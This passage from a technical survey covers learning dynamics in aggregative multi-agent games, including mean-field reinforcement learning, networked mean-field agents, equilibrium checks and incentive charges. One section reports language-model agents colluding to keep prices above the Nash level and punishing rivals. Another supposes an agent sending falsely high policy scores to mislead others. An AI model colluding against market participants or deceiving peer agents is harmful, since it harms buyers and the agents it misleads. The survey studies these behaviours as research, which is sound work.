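At a quantal response equilibrium, an agent could gain by always taking its best action. In 2024, Hussain and colleagues calculated the gain exactly. The Boltzmann rule gives r_s = T ln p_s plus a number that is the same for all actions, so the best payoff exceeds the agent's average payoff by

T × (the largest ln p_s − the average of ln p).

The largest of these gains over all agents measures how close the group is to a Nash equilibrium. At T = 8 in the market, for example, the probabilities are 0.838 and 0.162, the bracket is 0.266, and the gain is 2.1, as in the table. The bracket is at most 0.28 with two actions and 1.10 with ten. It is zero when the agent is equally likely to take every action, since all its actions then have the same payoff.

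Agents can therefore do badly even when none of them can gain much by changing alone. For example, 50 fully linked agents playing the coordination game at T = 50 meet all three conditions and converge to an even split. This is a Nash equilibrium, but each agent receives 24.5 on average and would receive 49 if everyone chose the same format. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists uniqueness among the benefits of smoothed choices. In the coordination game, smoothing makes the equilibrium unique by removing the two equilibria that the agents would prefer.

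Agents that keep cycling can also earn more than agents that settle. Hussain and colleagues (2023) prove a result for games played in pairs under two assumptions. The first is that the agents' probabilities, averaged over time, approach an equilibrium. The second is that, in the long run, no agent could have earned more per round by sticking to a single strategy. The agents' total payoff is then, on average, at least as high as in that equilibrium, although individual agents may earn less. In simulations of a game that rewards each of three agents for differing from the one before it, more exploration stopped the cycles but lowered the total payoff. More exploration also lowered the total payoff on average in random games with five and seven agents, though not in every game. The drivers on the two roads lost time by cycling because their steps were too large for the second assumption to hold.

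### Lowering the exploration rate step by step

Since enough exploration guarantees convergence and less exploration brings agents closer to a Nash equilibrium, the 2024 paper starts with a high T and lowers it gradually:

1. Set every agent's exploration rate high enough to meet one of the conditions, and let the agents learn until they settle.
2. Calculate how much each agent could gain by always taking its best action.
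3. Lower T by a small amount for the agent with the largest gain only, and let all agents learn again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities no longer settle, and keep the last equilibrium at which they did.

In a five-agent game, the possible gains fell for about 80,000 rounds, after which the agents stopped converging. Hussain and colleagues also applied the procedure to 500 random games with 15 agents on a ring, and report that it brought those agents closer to Nash equilibria too.

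In the coordination game with 50 fully linked agents, choices stay evenly split between the formats until T falls to 24.5. Just below that value, the even split becomes unstable, and any small difference in the agents' scores moves them towards one format. At T = 19.6, about 86 per cent of choices are for the same format, and the average payoff has risen from 24.5 to 36.9. Lowering T therefore also selects an equilibrium, and which format wins depends on chance.

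The agents can learn independently, but the procedure needs a coordinator that sees every agent's probabilities and decides whose T to lower.

### Counting what the others do

*Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (Kara and Başar, 2025) introduces a method for agents that can see what others do but do not know how it affects their own payoffs. In ordinary fictitious play with a finite list of actions, each agent records how often every other agent has taken each action, and plays its best response to those frequencies. In aggregate fictitious play, it records how often each set of counts has occurred, such as "two others chose rock and one chose paper", and responds to those frequencies instead.

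Ordinary and aggregate fictitious play can record different information. Suppose that an agent has two rivals who always choose the same action, both left in one round and both right in the next. Under ordinary fictitious play, the agent treats the rivals as independent and expects one left and one right half of the time. Under aggregate fictitious play, the agent's record correctly shows that this never happens. But if an agent's payoff is a sum over its rivals, only the average counts matter, and both records give one left and one right on average. Kara and Başar prove that in anonymous games with such payoffs the two methods always lead to the same actions. Aggregate fictitious play therefore converges whenever ordinary fictitious play does, for example in zero-sum games played in pairs and in games with a potential function. In games without such payoffs, the methods can behave differently,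 and whether the aggregate method can converge where the ordinary one does not is an open question.

An agent that does not know its payoffs also has to learn a table of them. With five agents and three actions, a table covering every combination of actions has 243 entries, while one based on counts has 45. The agent updates the table faster than its record of the counts, so its payoff estimates are nearly correct for the behaviour it currently expects. Occasionally, all agents choose at random in the same round to fill in entries they would otherwise rarely see. Under the same conditions as before, the frequencies of the agents' actions then converge to the neighbourhood of a Nash equilibrium.

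Kara and Başar tested the method on rock-paper-scissors with four agents, each playing against all the others and receiving a noisy payoff. All agents explored in a tenth of the rounds. Aggregate fictitious play approached the equilibrium faster than the version with the full table, and faster than individual Q-learning, which ignores the other agents' actions. The comparison covers only one small game, and the aggregate method had an advantage over Q-learning because its agents could see the counts and explore together.

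With 100 agents and three actions, the table of counts has 15,150 entries, more than the agents need in the games the theorem covers. When payoffs in an anonymous game add up over rivals, an agent's average payoff from each action is a weighted sum of the three counts, so nine weights describe all its payoffs. An agent that knew its payoffs had this form could estimate the nine weights directly, however many others were playing.

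## Neural-network agents in games with an aggregate

The Q-learners in the previous section kept one score for each action. When an agent's best action depends on a state that changes over time, such as the charge in a battery or the position of a robot, the agent has to learn a function Q(s, a), the total payoff it can expect if it takes action a in state s. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can approximate this function. Training adjusts numbers in the network, called weights, until its outputs fit the payoffs the agent has received.

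In a game, the value of an agent's action also depends on what the other agents do. With many agents, each state has far too many combinations of actions to learn about from experience.

### Replacing the others by their average

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the neighbours' separate actions with their average. Each agent learns Q(s, a, ā), where ā lists the share of its neighbours that took each action. After each round it updates

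new Q(s, a, ā) = (1 − α) Q(s, a, ā) + α [payoff + γ v(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, v(s′) is what the agent expects to earn from there, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later payoffs.

In one of their examples, each agent has four neighbours and chooses up or down. An agent receives 2 if all four match its choice, 1 if three do, and so on down to −2 if none do. Suppose an agent and all its neighbours choose down, and the agent's value for this case is 0.82. With α = 0.1 and no later payoffs, the value rises to 0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82) = 0.94. The agent needs ten values, two for each of the five possible numbers of neighbours choosing up, whereas a table of everybody's actions would need 32. The gap widens with more neighbours, while the input to a neural network stays the same size.

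To justify the step, Yang and colleagues assume that the value of a joint action is an average of terms, each involving only one neighbour. They then expand each term around the neighbours' average action ā. The first-order parts cancel because the neighbours' deviations from ā add up to zero, so the error comes from the second-order parts. If the terms' curvature never exceeds M, the error is at most M, however many neighbours there are.

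Yang and colleagues expect the errors from different neighbours to cancel, but this fails if the function curves the same way everywhere. In the factory example, where smoke is the square of output, two neighbours that produce 5 and 15 emit an average of 125 units each, but a neighbour that produces the average output of 10 would emit only 100. The approximation is too low because the curvature causes an error of the same sign for both neighbours.

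If the list of actions is finite, an agent can avoid this error by using the share of neighbours taking each action. Half the neighbours emit 25 and half emit 225, so the weighted sum is exactly 125. A network that learns such a sum makes no error as long as the assumption about separate terms holds. It fails if some neighbours matter more than others, or if the next state depends on who did what. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with part of this problem by keeping one average for each type of agent. In a battle, for example, it matters whether the attacking half of the neighbours are allies or enemies.

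### Neighbours are not the population

An agent can respond to the average of its neighbours or of the whole population, and the two can lead to different predictions. Yang and colleagues placed 400 agents on a 20 × 20 grid, where each agent again chose up or down and gained from matching its four neighbours. This is the coordination game of the previous section, and physicists know it as the Ising model of magnetism.

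In the smooth version of Q-learning, the even split between the two choices becomes unstable when the exploration rate falls below 2, half the number of neighbours. Both the simulated agents and a standard physics simulation lined up only when the rate was below about 1.2. If payoffs are on the scale of the small example above, the exact threshold for an infinite grid is 1.13.

The smooth version overstates the threshold because it replaces neighbours' choices with their probabilities. Real neighbours form clusters, and an agent at the edge of a cluster sees a mixture even when most of the population agrees. Yang and colleagues' agents avoid this error because they respond to what their own four neighbours do. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) explicitly assumes that an agent's neighbours choose independently,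 given the population's average strategy. An exact analysis would have to track the correlations between neighbours' choices, which is rarely feasible for large groups.

### What the convergence proof needs

The method is circular because each agent's choice depends on ā, and ā depends on everyone's choices. Yang and colleagues avoid this circularity by letting agents respond to the previous average. In the five-firm market, firms that had learned the right values and did not explore would then all best-respond simultaneously and overshoot the equilibrium.

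Exploration can prevent this. The paper proves that the agents' responses form a contraction if their choices are random enough. But its convergence theorem also requires exploration to fade to zero, which makes that condition harder to meet.

The theorem also assumes that every game met during training has an equilibrium of one of two kinds. In the first kind, no other set of actions gives any agent more. In the second, no agent loses when the others depart from the equilibrium. The five-firm market has neither. Every firm would earn more if all cut their output, and if the other four raise theirs from 10 to 14, a firm that stays at 10 receives −30 instead of 50. Yang and colleagues report that learning often converges without this assumption, so the theorem explains little about when it does.

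Their largest test had 100, 500 or 1,000 agents, each choosing a whole number from 0 to 9. All of them shared a payoff that depends on the total x:

x exp(−(x − 400)²/200²).

Every method did well with 100 agents, but this is weak evidence because agents who choose at random produce a total of about 450, close to the best total of about 445. With 500 agents, random choices produce a total of about 2,250. The payoff there is practically zero, and no single agent can change the total enough to affect it noticeably. The four methods without a mean-field term failed at 500 and 1,000 agents, while the two with one learned to produce a good total. Since all the agents want the same thing, the test measures coordination under noise, and agents with conflicting interests could behave differently.

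### Mean-field games

In Yang and colleagues' method, ā summarizes only actions. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that agents in mean-field games, the continuum models mentioned earlier, also respond to the distribution of states, such as how many robots are in each part of a warehouse.

An equilibrium of a mean-field game consists of a policy and a population distribution, where the policy is a best response to the distribution and the distribution is the one that arises when everyone follows the policy. In a game with N agents, the same policy is an approximate equilibrium, and the most an agent could gain by changing policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The equilibrium is only approximate partly because the share of agents in each place varies by chance. If each agent is in a given place with probability 1/2, the share there typically differs from 50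 per cent by five percentage points with 100 agents and by half a point with 10,000.

The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is to guess a distribution, find the best policy against it, compute the distribution that policy produces, and repeat. This is simultaneous best response again, and it converges if each step is a contraction. Benjamin and Abate (2023), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, explain that proofs usually obtain the contraction by regularisation, which adds a bonus for random choices like the one in the quantal response equilibrium.

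Suppose a large crowd chooses between two beaches, and a visitor's payoff is minus the share of the crowd on the same beach. With exploration rate T, each repetition multiplies a small distance from the even split by −1/(2T). At T = 1, if one beach starts with 60 per cent of the crowd, its share moves to 45, then 52.5, and settles at 50. At T = 0.25, the same starting share moves to 31, then 82, and eventually alternates between 2 and 98. The exploration bonus usually shifts the equilibrium too, but not in this symmetric example.

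Other methods, such as fictitious play, use information from past rounds instead of the bonus. Online mirror descent adds up the value functions from all past rounds and applies the Boltzmann rule to the sum. With a single state, this is the multiplicative-weights rule of the two-road example, so steps that are too large can still cause cycles and chaos.

*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) describes these methods and an alternative based on linear programming. If one agent in a fixed environment has an estimate of the states' values that is not too low in any state, the slack of an action is the amount by which the estimate exceeds what the action can bring. The estimate and the policy are both optimal exactly when the agent never takes an action with positive slack. If payoffs and movements are calculated from the population's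 own distribution, the same condition describes an equilibrium of a mean-field game. An algorithm can then search for a distribution and an estimate together, without requiring the best-response step to be a contraction.

Kara and Başar note that learning algorithms for mean-field games generally need an oracle, a separate program that supplies the distribution of the infinite population. A real group of robots has no such program, and each robot may see only the robots near it.

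### Counting through neighbours and copying their policies

Benjamin and Abate study groups that learn while they operate, with no oracle and no chance to restart. In *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2024), each agent has its own neural network and uses messages for two purposes.

One approach for agents that see only part of the population is to estimate its full distribution. Each agent counts the others in the places it can see, exchanges counts with its neighbours, and assumes that the remaining agents are spread evenly over the unreported places. Suppose 500 agents occupy 100 cells. An agent sees 20 cells with 150 agents in them, and its neighbours report 30 more cells with 200. It then assumes that the remaining 150 agents are in the other 50 cells, three in each. The agents share only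 counts, so one agent's guesses do not affect the others' estimates. The method needs accurate counts and a known population size.

The other is to spread good policies. Each agent tries its newly trained policy for some steps, adds up the payoffs, and sends the policy and this score to its neighbours. Each agent then chooses between its own policy and those it received, and is more likely to choose one with a higher score.

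For the tabular version, the 2023 paper proves that the error bound lies between that of a central learner, whose policy everybody copies, and that of agents who learn alone. The bound depends on the network's diameter d, the number of links between the two agents furthest apart. If agents always adopt the highest-scoring policy, roughly (1 − 1/d)^C of the gap to the central learner remains after C rounds of messages, and d rounds close it. With a diameter of 10, 90 per cent of the gap remains after one round and 59 per cent after five.

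These guarantees do not cover the experiments. Benjamin and Abate found that the algorithms in the proofs learned too slowly to be useful, so they let agents store and reuse past experience, and took larger learning steps than the proofs allow.

### Five hundred agents on a grid

In one experiment from the 2024 paper, 500 agents moved on a 100 × 100 grid with a target in each corner. An agent at a target received a reward equal to the share of the population there with it. An agent anywhere else, or alone at a target, received −1. The agents therefore had to agree on a corner without being told which. In each iteration, they gathered experience for 50 steps, tested their new policies for 20 steps and exchanged messages once. Each agent's policy depended only on its own position.

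Over ten trials, the networked agents earned much more than both a centrally trained group and agents that learned alone. They converged in well under 100 iterations, whereas the tabular version needed about 200 on a 16 × 16 grid.

The agents that learned alone hardly improved, yet by the usual measure they were about as close to equilibrium as the others. If all the agents are scattered across the grid, one that goes to a corner alone still receives −1. No agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so the scattered agents are in a Nash equilibrium even if they have learned nothing.

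The comparison with central training is weaker evidence for communication than it seems, because the central group copied the network of one arbitrarily chosen agent, while the networked agents tended to copy the best of several. Benjamin and Abate's proof that communication helps relies on this difference, so a central learner that also compared policies might do as well as the networked agents.

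In another game, agents earn more in less crowded places. The networked agents again did best, which Benjamin and Abate take as evidence that selfish agents have an incentive to communicate. But the experiment compares groups in which everyone communicates with groups in which nobody does. A selfish agent might do even better by listening without sending anything, or by attaching a high score to a policy that leads the others to a crowded place.

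Two smaller tests on a 10 × 10 grid used the estimated distribution. In one, agents fled from a shark that moves towards the largest crowd, and in the other they pushed an object to the edge of the grid. Agents with estimates did almost as well as agents who saw the true distribution, except when pushing the object with a short communication range, where they did slightly worse.

Agents have less reason to lie when they all work for the group's total payoff. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (Benjamin and Abate, 2025) extends the method to that case, with agents estimating the population's average payoff from their neighbours. Here too, communication raised payoffs faster than central or independent learning. In one class of games, a shorter communication range helped the agents converge.

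### Language models in a two-firm market

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also play these games. The experimenter describes the game in a text prompt, and the model replies with an action. After each round, the model receives the results and chooses again.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used Google's Gemini Pro. In their Cournot game, each agent receives x_i (15 − X), where x_i is its own output and X is total output. With two agents, this is the reference example with a = 7.5 and K = 1/2, in different payoff units. In the Nash equilibrium, each agent produces 5 and earns 25. If they cooperated, each would produce 3.75 and earn 28.1.

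The result depended on the prompt. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over several rounds changed their output slowly, and where they ended up depended on their first moves. With hints about cooperation, they moved away from the Nash equilibrium together:

| Round | Output of agent 1 | Output of agent 2 | Profit of agent 1 | Profit of agent 2 |
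|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 24 | 30 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 4 | 27.2 | 29 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

The agents ended 25 per cent below the Nash output, whereas the imitators of an earlier section produce more than the Nash output. When the experimenters made one agent produce 5.625, the other raised its output to 5, above its best response of 4.69. The extra output punished the rival but also reduced the agent's own profit. Cooperation also broke down near the end. In round nine one agent raised its output to 4.5, and in the last round the other produced 5.25, the best response to 4.5.

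The version of the prompt that Yao and colleagues print is for a related game in which agents bid for a share of a resource. It tells the agents to signal cooperation with a low bid, to match an opponent's low bid and to punish exploitation. The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry out a retaliatory strategy, but not that it would find one by itself.

Yao and colleagues describe the run with a number θ, the weight an agent puts on the other's profit, which rises from 0 to 1 over the five rounds. But they calculate θ from each action with a single equation, so almost any action would fit some value of θ. Their proposed formula for how θ changes includes the share of rounds still to come, which falls below 1 after the first round, so the formula cannot produce the observed rise to 1.

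### When the agents see only the total

Larger groups also learned to cooperate if everyone could see each agent's action, but they behaved erratically when they saw only the sum of the actions. Payoffs depend only on the sum, so the two versions are mathematically equivalent, and Yao and colleagues conclude from the difference in behaviour that the models are not entirely rational.

They are equivalent for an agent that wants to play a best response, but cooperation requires more information. In this game a cooperating group produces 7.5 in total whatever its size, so a fair share is 3.75 in a group of two and 1.5 in a group of five. An agent that does not know the size of the group cannot work out its share, and if the total is too high, it cannot tell who broke the agreement. The agents' written reasoning supports this explanation. When they did not know the group's size, they gave less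 weight to the common good because they could not estimate the others' payoffs.

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) gave their agents, mostly GPT-4, even less information. The agents saw their own past decisions, total production, prices and profits, but not the formula for the price. Each chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. Against opponents that always played the Nash strategy or a best response, the agents chose close to the optimum. When they played each other, they still cooperated, producing less than the Nash output and keeping prices high.

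The paper's introduction says that prices sometimes reached 200 per cent of the Nash price. The abstract says 200 per cent above it, which would be three times the Nash price. Either figure needs a comparison with the price at which the firms' joint profit is highest. Leaving investment aside, with two identical firms that price is

(1 + ε/2)/(1 + ε)

times the Nash price, where ε is the percentage change in price when total output rises by one per cent. This is 1.5 for ε = −0.5 and 3 for ε = −0.8. Doubling the price could therefore mean partial collusion in one market and a costly mistake in another. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses a market with several products, in which the aggregate has one total per product, and measures language models against both the Nash and the monopoly outcome.

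Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the high prices were not simply mistakes. The models' investment decisions, which affect only their own costs, were close to optimal, while their production was far below the Nash level. In markets with firms of different sizes, small firms produced at about the Nash level or above it, and only medium-sized and large firms produced less. A model that always produced too little would not show this pattern.

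They could also restore Nash prices by making a few of the largest firms play best responses. With a straight-line demand curve, this works because n best-responding firms raise their combined output by n/(n + 1) units for each unit the other firms cut. One such firm makes up for half of the cut and three make up for three quarters, so cutting output raises the price much less.

### Playing without learning

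In these market experiments, the models' weights are fixed. An agent adapts only through the results added to its prompt, and each new session starts from the same weights. A hundred sessions are therefore a hundred samples of one model's behaviour, and they don't show what it would do after training on the payoffs.

In the first round of the Gemini run, both agents chose 5, the exact Nash output, before they had seen any result. They must have calculated it from the formula in the prompt or known it from their training data, since Cournot markets are common in economics textbooks. The earlier sections were about whether a learning rule leads players to an equilibrium, but these agents started at one and moved away when the prompt suggested something better.

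Two-firm markets are also a poor test of stability, because even simultaneous best responses converge in them. Yao and colleagues expect agents told to maximise their immediate profit to reach the Nash equilibrium. But in larger markets with linear demand, agents that followed this instruction literally and responded to the last round would overshoot, as the five firms did. A language model might notice the swings and correct for them, which would be worth testing with five firms that see only the total. To study learning as well, an experimenter could train the models on the payoffs from each session and check whether later sessions end closer to the equilibrium.

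## Judging what the agents have learned

The learning curve is usually flat by the end of a training run, but the agents may still be changing their actions. They may also have settled on actions that some of them would benefit from changing, or reached an equilibrium where they all get lower payoffs than they could. These problems are easiest to check for in that order.

### Has play settled?

The average action can stay constant while every player's action keeps changing. Suppose six players are arranged on a ring, each responding to the average of its two neighbours with a = 30 and K = 2, and all switch to their best responses at the same time. If they start at 12, 11, 9, 8, 9 and 11, they move to 8, 9, 11, 12, 11 and 9, then back, and alternate between the two forever. The average over the six players is 10 in every round.

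Averaging over time can also hide the movement, as it did for the drivers on the two roads. The five firms that alternate between 0 and 30 have a time average of 15, which is not even the equilibrium. It is safer to record each player's highest and lowest actions over a window long enough to contain several cycles.

A small change from one round to the next is weak evidence that the agents have converged if their learning steps shrink. A player whose step size in round k is 1/k moves a thousandth of the way to its target in round 1,000. Dividing the change by the step size gives the player's distance from its target at the start of the round.

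### How much could one player gain?

A player's possible gain is the best payoff it could get with the other players' actions held fixed, minus its current payoff. If the largest possible gain over all players is ε, the actions form an ε-Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium when ε is zero.

In the reference example, the gain is half the squared distance between a player's action and its best response, as long as the best response is above zero. When nine players all respond to each other, with a = 1 and K = 2, each chooses 1/3 in equilibrium, for a total of 3, and receives a payoff of 1/18, or about 0.056.

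Now suppose that three of them choose 1 and the other six choose 0. This is not an equilibrium, although the total is still 3 and someone who saw only the total would take it for one. For a player choosing 1, the others average 1/4, so its best response is 1/2, and switching would raise its payoff from 0 to 0.125. A player choosing 0 would gain 0.031 by moving to 1/4.

Actions can be far from equilibrium even when no player can gain much by changing only its own action. If four of the nine players choose 0.47, four choose 0.20 and one chooses 0.33, nobody can gain more than about 0.005, a tenth of the equilibrium payoff, but eight of the nine actions are about 40 per cent too high or too low.

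When the payoffs come from a simulator, the usual method is to freeze all agents but one and train that one again from scratch. The measured gain is a lower bound on the true gain, because the training may miss a better action. Agents that keep exploring will show some gain even at a quantal response equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, we cannot tell from a gain of zero which others the agents might have reached from a different start.

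### Nash or Wardrop?

Agents may have settled at a Wardrop equilibrium because their learning rule treats the aggregate as fixed. The Cournot market shows how much this matters. With a price of A − bX and a unit cost of c, firm i's marginal profit is

A − c − bX − b x_i.

The last term is the firm's own effect on the price. At a Nash equilibrium the expression is zero for every firm, and summing over N firms gives total output X = (A − c)/b × N/(N + 1). Firms that ignore their own effect drop the last term and expand until X = (A − c)/b, where the price equals the unit cost. The two totals differ by (A − c)/(b(N + 1)).

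The table uses the earlier market, where the price is 70 − X and the unit cost is 10. The last column shows how much one firm could gain by deviating from the Wardrop equilibrium in which all firms produce the same amount.

| Firms | Nash total | Wardrop total | Nash profit per firm | Gain from leaving Wardrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 100 | 36 |
| 9 | 54 | 60 | 36 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 60 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

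The gain is 900/N². As the number of firms grows, the gain approaches a quarter of the Nash profit, because both shrink at the same rate. This is the same share found earlier for 100 firms.

Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017), in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, give general bounds for games with an average as the aggregate. Let R be the largest size of any player's action, and L the fastest rate at which a player's cost can change with the average. Then every Wardrop equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium with

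ε = 2RL/N.

The proof starts from the definition of a Wardrop equilibrium, at which no player could gain by moving if the average stayed fixed. A player that moves shifts the average by at most 2R/N, which changes its cost by at most L times that amount.

A second bound applies to the players' actions. The vector of the players' marginal costs can be computed with or without each player's own effect on the average. The two versions differ by at most L/N in each entry, so the Euclidean norm of their difference is at most L/√N. If either version is strongly monotone with constant α, the Euclidean distance between the Nash and Wardrop equilibria is at most L/(α√N). When the players share a limit on their combined use, this bound holds for the equilibria in which they bear the burden of the limit equally.

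We can compare both bounds with the exact figures for the payoff 30x_i − x_i²/2 − 2x_i x̄, with actions capped at 30. For 100 players, the bound on the gain is 36 and the true gain is 0.02. The bound on the distance is 6 and the true distance is 0.66. The true gain shrinks as 1/N², much faster than its bound, while the true distance shrinks as 1/√N, the same rate as its bound.

The second bound fails for firms with constant unit costs. If the price depends on average output, α for the Nash list shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the bound grows with N. This is unavoidable. When the price equals the unit cost and firms ignore their effect on it, no firm cares how much it produces, so any division of the 60 units is a Wardrop equilibrium. Paccagnan and colleagues show that the averages still approach each other in such games.

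Wardrop equilibria also take less computation than Nash equilibria. In *Distributed Algorithm for Robust Wardrop Equilibrium in Uncertain Aggregative Congestion Games*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) count five main operations to compute a player's marginal cost in the Nash case and three in the Wardrop case, so the Nash case needs 67 per cent more. For ten million electric cars, they estimate that the gap between the two equilibria is on the order of 3 × 10⁻⁴. This estimate is 1/√N and leaves out the constants that multiply it, which depend on prices and on how much each car can draw.

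### Is the equilibrium any good?

The nine players with a = 1 and K = 2 each receive 1/18 in equilibrium. If they all chose the same action x, each would receive x − 2.5x², which reaches its maximum of 1/10 at x = 1/5. More generally, the best common action is a/(1 + 2K), but the equilibrium action is a/(1 + K), which gives each player a fraction (1 + 2K)/(1 + K)² of the best common payoff. For K = 2, this fraction is 5/9.

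When actions are complements, the players do too little. For K = −1/4 they choose 4/3, although 2 would be best for them jointly, and they lose 11 per cent of the best payoff.

Acting alike is best for the group only when K is at most (N − 1)/2. The Cournot market lies on that boundary, so joint profit depends on total output and not on who produces it. Above it, the group does best when some players do more than others.

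Equilibria in aggregative games are almost never efficient, where efficient means that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. To see why, suppose that an equilibrium were efficient and everybody active. No small change in any action could then raise a suitably weighted sum of the payoffs. Let r_j be the weighted effect on player j of a slightly higher total, with j's own action held fixed. If player i does a little more, its own payoff does not change to first order, because it is already at its best response. The effects on all the others must therefore add up to zero:

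the sum of r_j over all j except i = 0, for every player i.

Subtracting one player's equation from another's shows that all the r_j are equal. Since N − 1 of them add up to zero, each must be zero. The equilibrium can be efficient only if no player would prefer a slightly higher or lower total. In the reference example with K = 2, every active player would prefer a lower total.

Dubey, Mas-Colell and Shubik proved a version of this in 1980 for much more general kinds of action, though their proof requires payoffs that change smoothly. In 1996, Corchón and Wilkie designed a scheme for financing a public good in which each person names a price per unit and an amount to add. If the prices together cover the unit cost, everybody pays the price they named. Otherwise, the good is not supplied. Naming a slightly lower price can stop the good from being supplied, so nobody gains by doing this, and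 the scheme has efficient equilibria.

An outcome that is good for the players may be bad for others. If the five firms cut their output from 10 to 6 each, their joint profit rises from 500 to 900. But the buyers' surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, falls from 1,250 to 450. The sum of profit and surplus is therefore higher at the firms' Nash equilibrium than at their cooperative outcome.

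### When unsettled play pays more

Agents that fail the first check do not always earn less. The 2023 theorem of Hussain and colleagues, described earlier, gives conditions under which agents in pairwise games earn at least the equilibrium total without settling. If no agent could have done better in the long run with one fixed strategy, each earns at least what its own time-averaged strategy would have earned. Because payoffs in pairwise games are linear in each neighbour's strategy, the agents together earn at least the total payoff of their averaged strategies. The theorem assumes that the averaged strategies approach the equilibrium, so their total payoff approaches the equilibrium total.

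Their game of three agents who each gain by differing from the one before shows how the total payoff can exceed its equilibrium value. In its simplest version, the agents form a circle, and each chooses heads or tails and receives 1 if its choice differs from that of the agent before it. The total is 0 if all three match and 2 otherwise. In equilibrium every agent chooses at random, so all three match a quarter of the time and the total averages 1.5. Agents that cycle among the other combinations avoid some of the rounds in which all three match.

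The theorem holds only in the long run, so all the agents can earn less than they would in equilibrium for a while. The six players on the ring earn 47 each on average, compared with 50 in equilibrium. The theorem does not apply to them, because any of them could have earned 50 by always choosing 10.

### Steering with a charge

An operator who can charge the players can move the equilibrium. In the reference example, one more unit from player i costs the other players K m_i in total, because it adds 1/(N − 1) to the average that each of them faces. Player i ignores this cost. If the operator charges it K m_i per unit, its marginal payoff becomes

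a − x_i − 2K m_i,

which is also the effect of x_i on the sum of all payoffs. The best response is now max(0, a − 2K m_i), and the nine players settle at 1/(1 + 4) = 1/5.

At that point the charge is 2/5 per unit, so each player pays 0.08 and is left with 0.02, less than the 0.056 it had before. The players gain only if they get the money back in a way that does not depend on their own actions. For example, the operator could fix the charge at 2/5 and share each player's payment among the other eight.

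A charge that follows current play also makes learning harder, because it doubles the reaction strength from 2 to 4. Players who move halfway to their best responses each round converge without the charge, but with it their shared error grows by half each round. A fixed charge of 2/5 leaves the reaction strength at 2, but the operator has to know a and K to calculate it.

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by changing the charge more slowly than the players learn. In each round the operator moves every player's charge part of the way towards that player's externality, which is the cost the player's last unit imposes on the others. Suppose the nine players settle completely between updates and the operator moves 30 per cent of the way each time.

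| Updates so far | Charge per unit | Action | Payoff before the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.217 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.208 | 0.100 |

If the charges stop changing, each equals the externality at the current equilibrium, so every player faces the full marginal cost of its action and the outcome is the social optimum. Maheshwari and colleagues prove this for games with one equilibrium for every set of charges and a strictly convex social cost. Players can use any learning rule that would converge if the charges were fixed. For games on a network with quadratic costs and a target action for each player, they prove convergence from any starting point if any two players influence each other equally and the game passes the eigenvalue test.

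The usual alternative is to adjust charges in whichever direction lowers total cost, but this can get stuck. In one example, drivers choose between two identical roads, and the delay on each equals the share of drivers using it. If the tolls differ by more than 1, everybody takes the road with the lower toll. A small change in either toll then moves nobody, so the operator sees no reason to change them, although total delay is twice the minimum. With charges based on externalities, the toll on the full road instead moves towards 1 and the toll on the empty road towards 0, until drivers spread out and both tolls settle at 1/2.

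Charges can create new equilibria. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) studies tolls that track the current externality in congestion games with different types of driver, and finds that suboptimal equilibria can remain. The same happens with two players who have K = 0.8, where the first has a = 1 and the second has a = 0.9. Without a charge, they have one equilibrium, with a total payoff of 0.34. With the charge K m_i, they have two stable equilibria. In one, the first player does everything and the total payoff is 0.5. In the other, the second player does everything and the total is 0.405. The starting point determines which one they reach.

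The operator may also not know the players' costs. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) presents a method for learning these costs from noisy responses while adjusting the incentives, in games where actions change a shared state. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) tests another way of updating incentives on five players in a one-way network, both when the players reach equilibrium immediately and when they respond to each other round by round.

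### Charging cars overnight

Suppose nine electric cars each need 2 units of energy, split between the evening and the night. Households use 1 unit per car in the evening and nothing at night, and the price in each period equals the total demand per car.

| Outcome | Evening charging per car | Night charging per car | Evening price | Night price | Bill per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wardrop equilibrium | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.000 |
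| Nash equilibrium | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 2.955 |
| Lowest bills for the cars | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.875 |

At the Wardrop equilibrium, the car owners together pay 4 per cent more than the lowest total possible for them, so the price of anarchy, the ratio of these two totals, is 1.04. But the equilibrium keeps total demand flat, which minimises the combined bill of car owners and households. When the car owners' total bill is lowest, households pay 1.75 per unit instead of 1.50.

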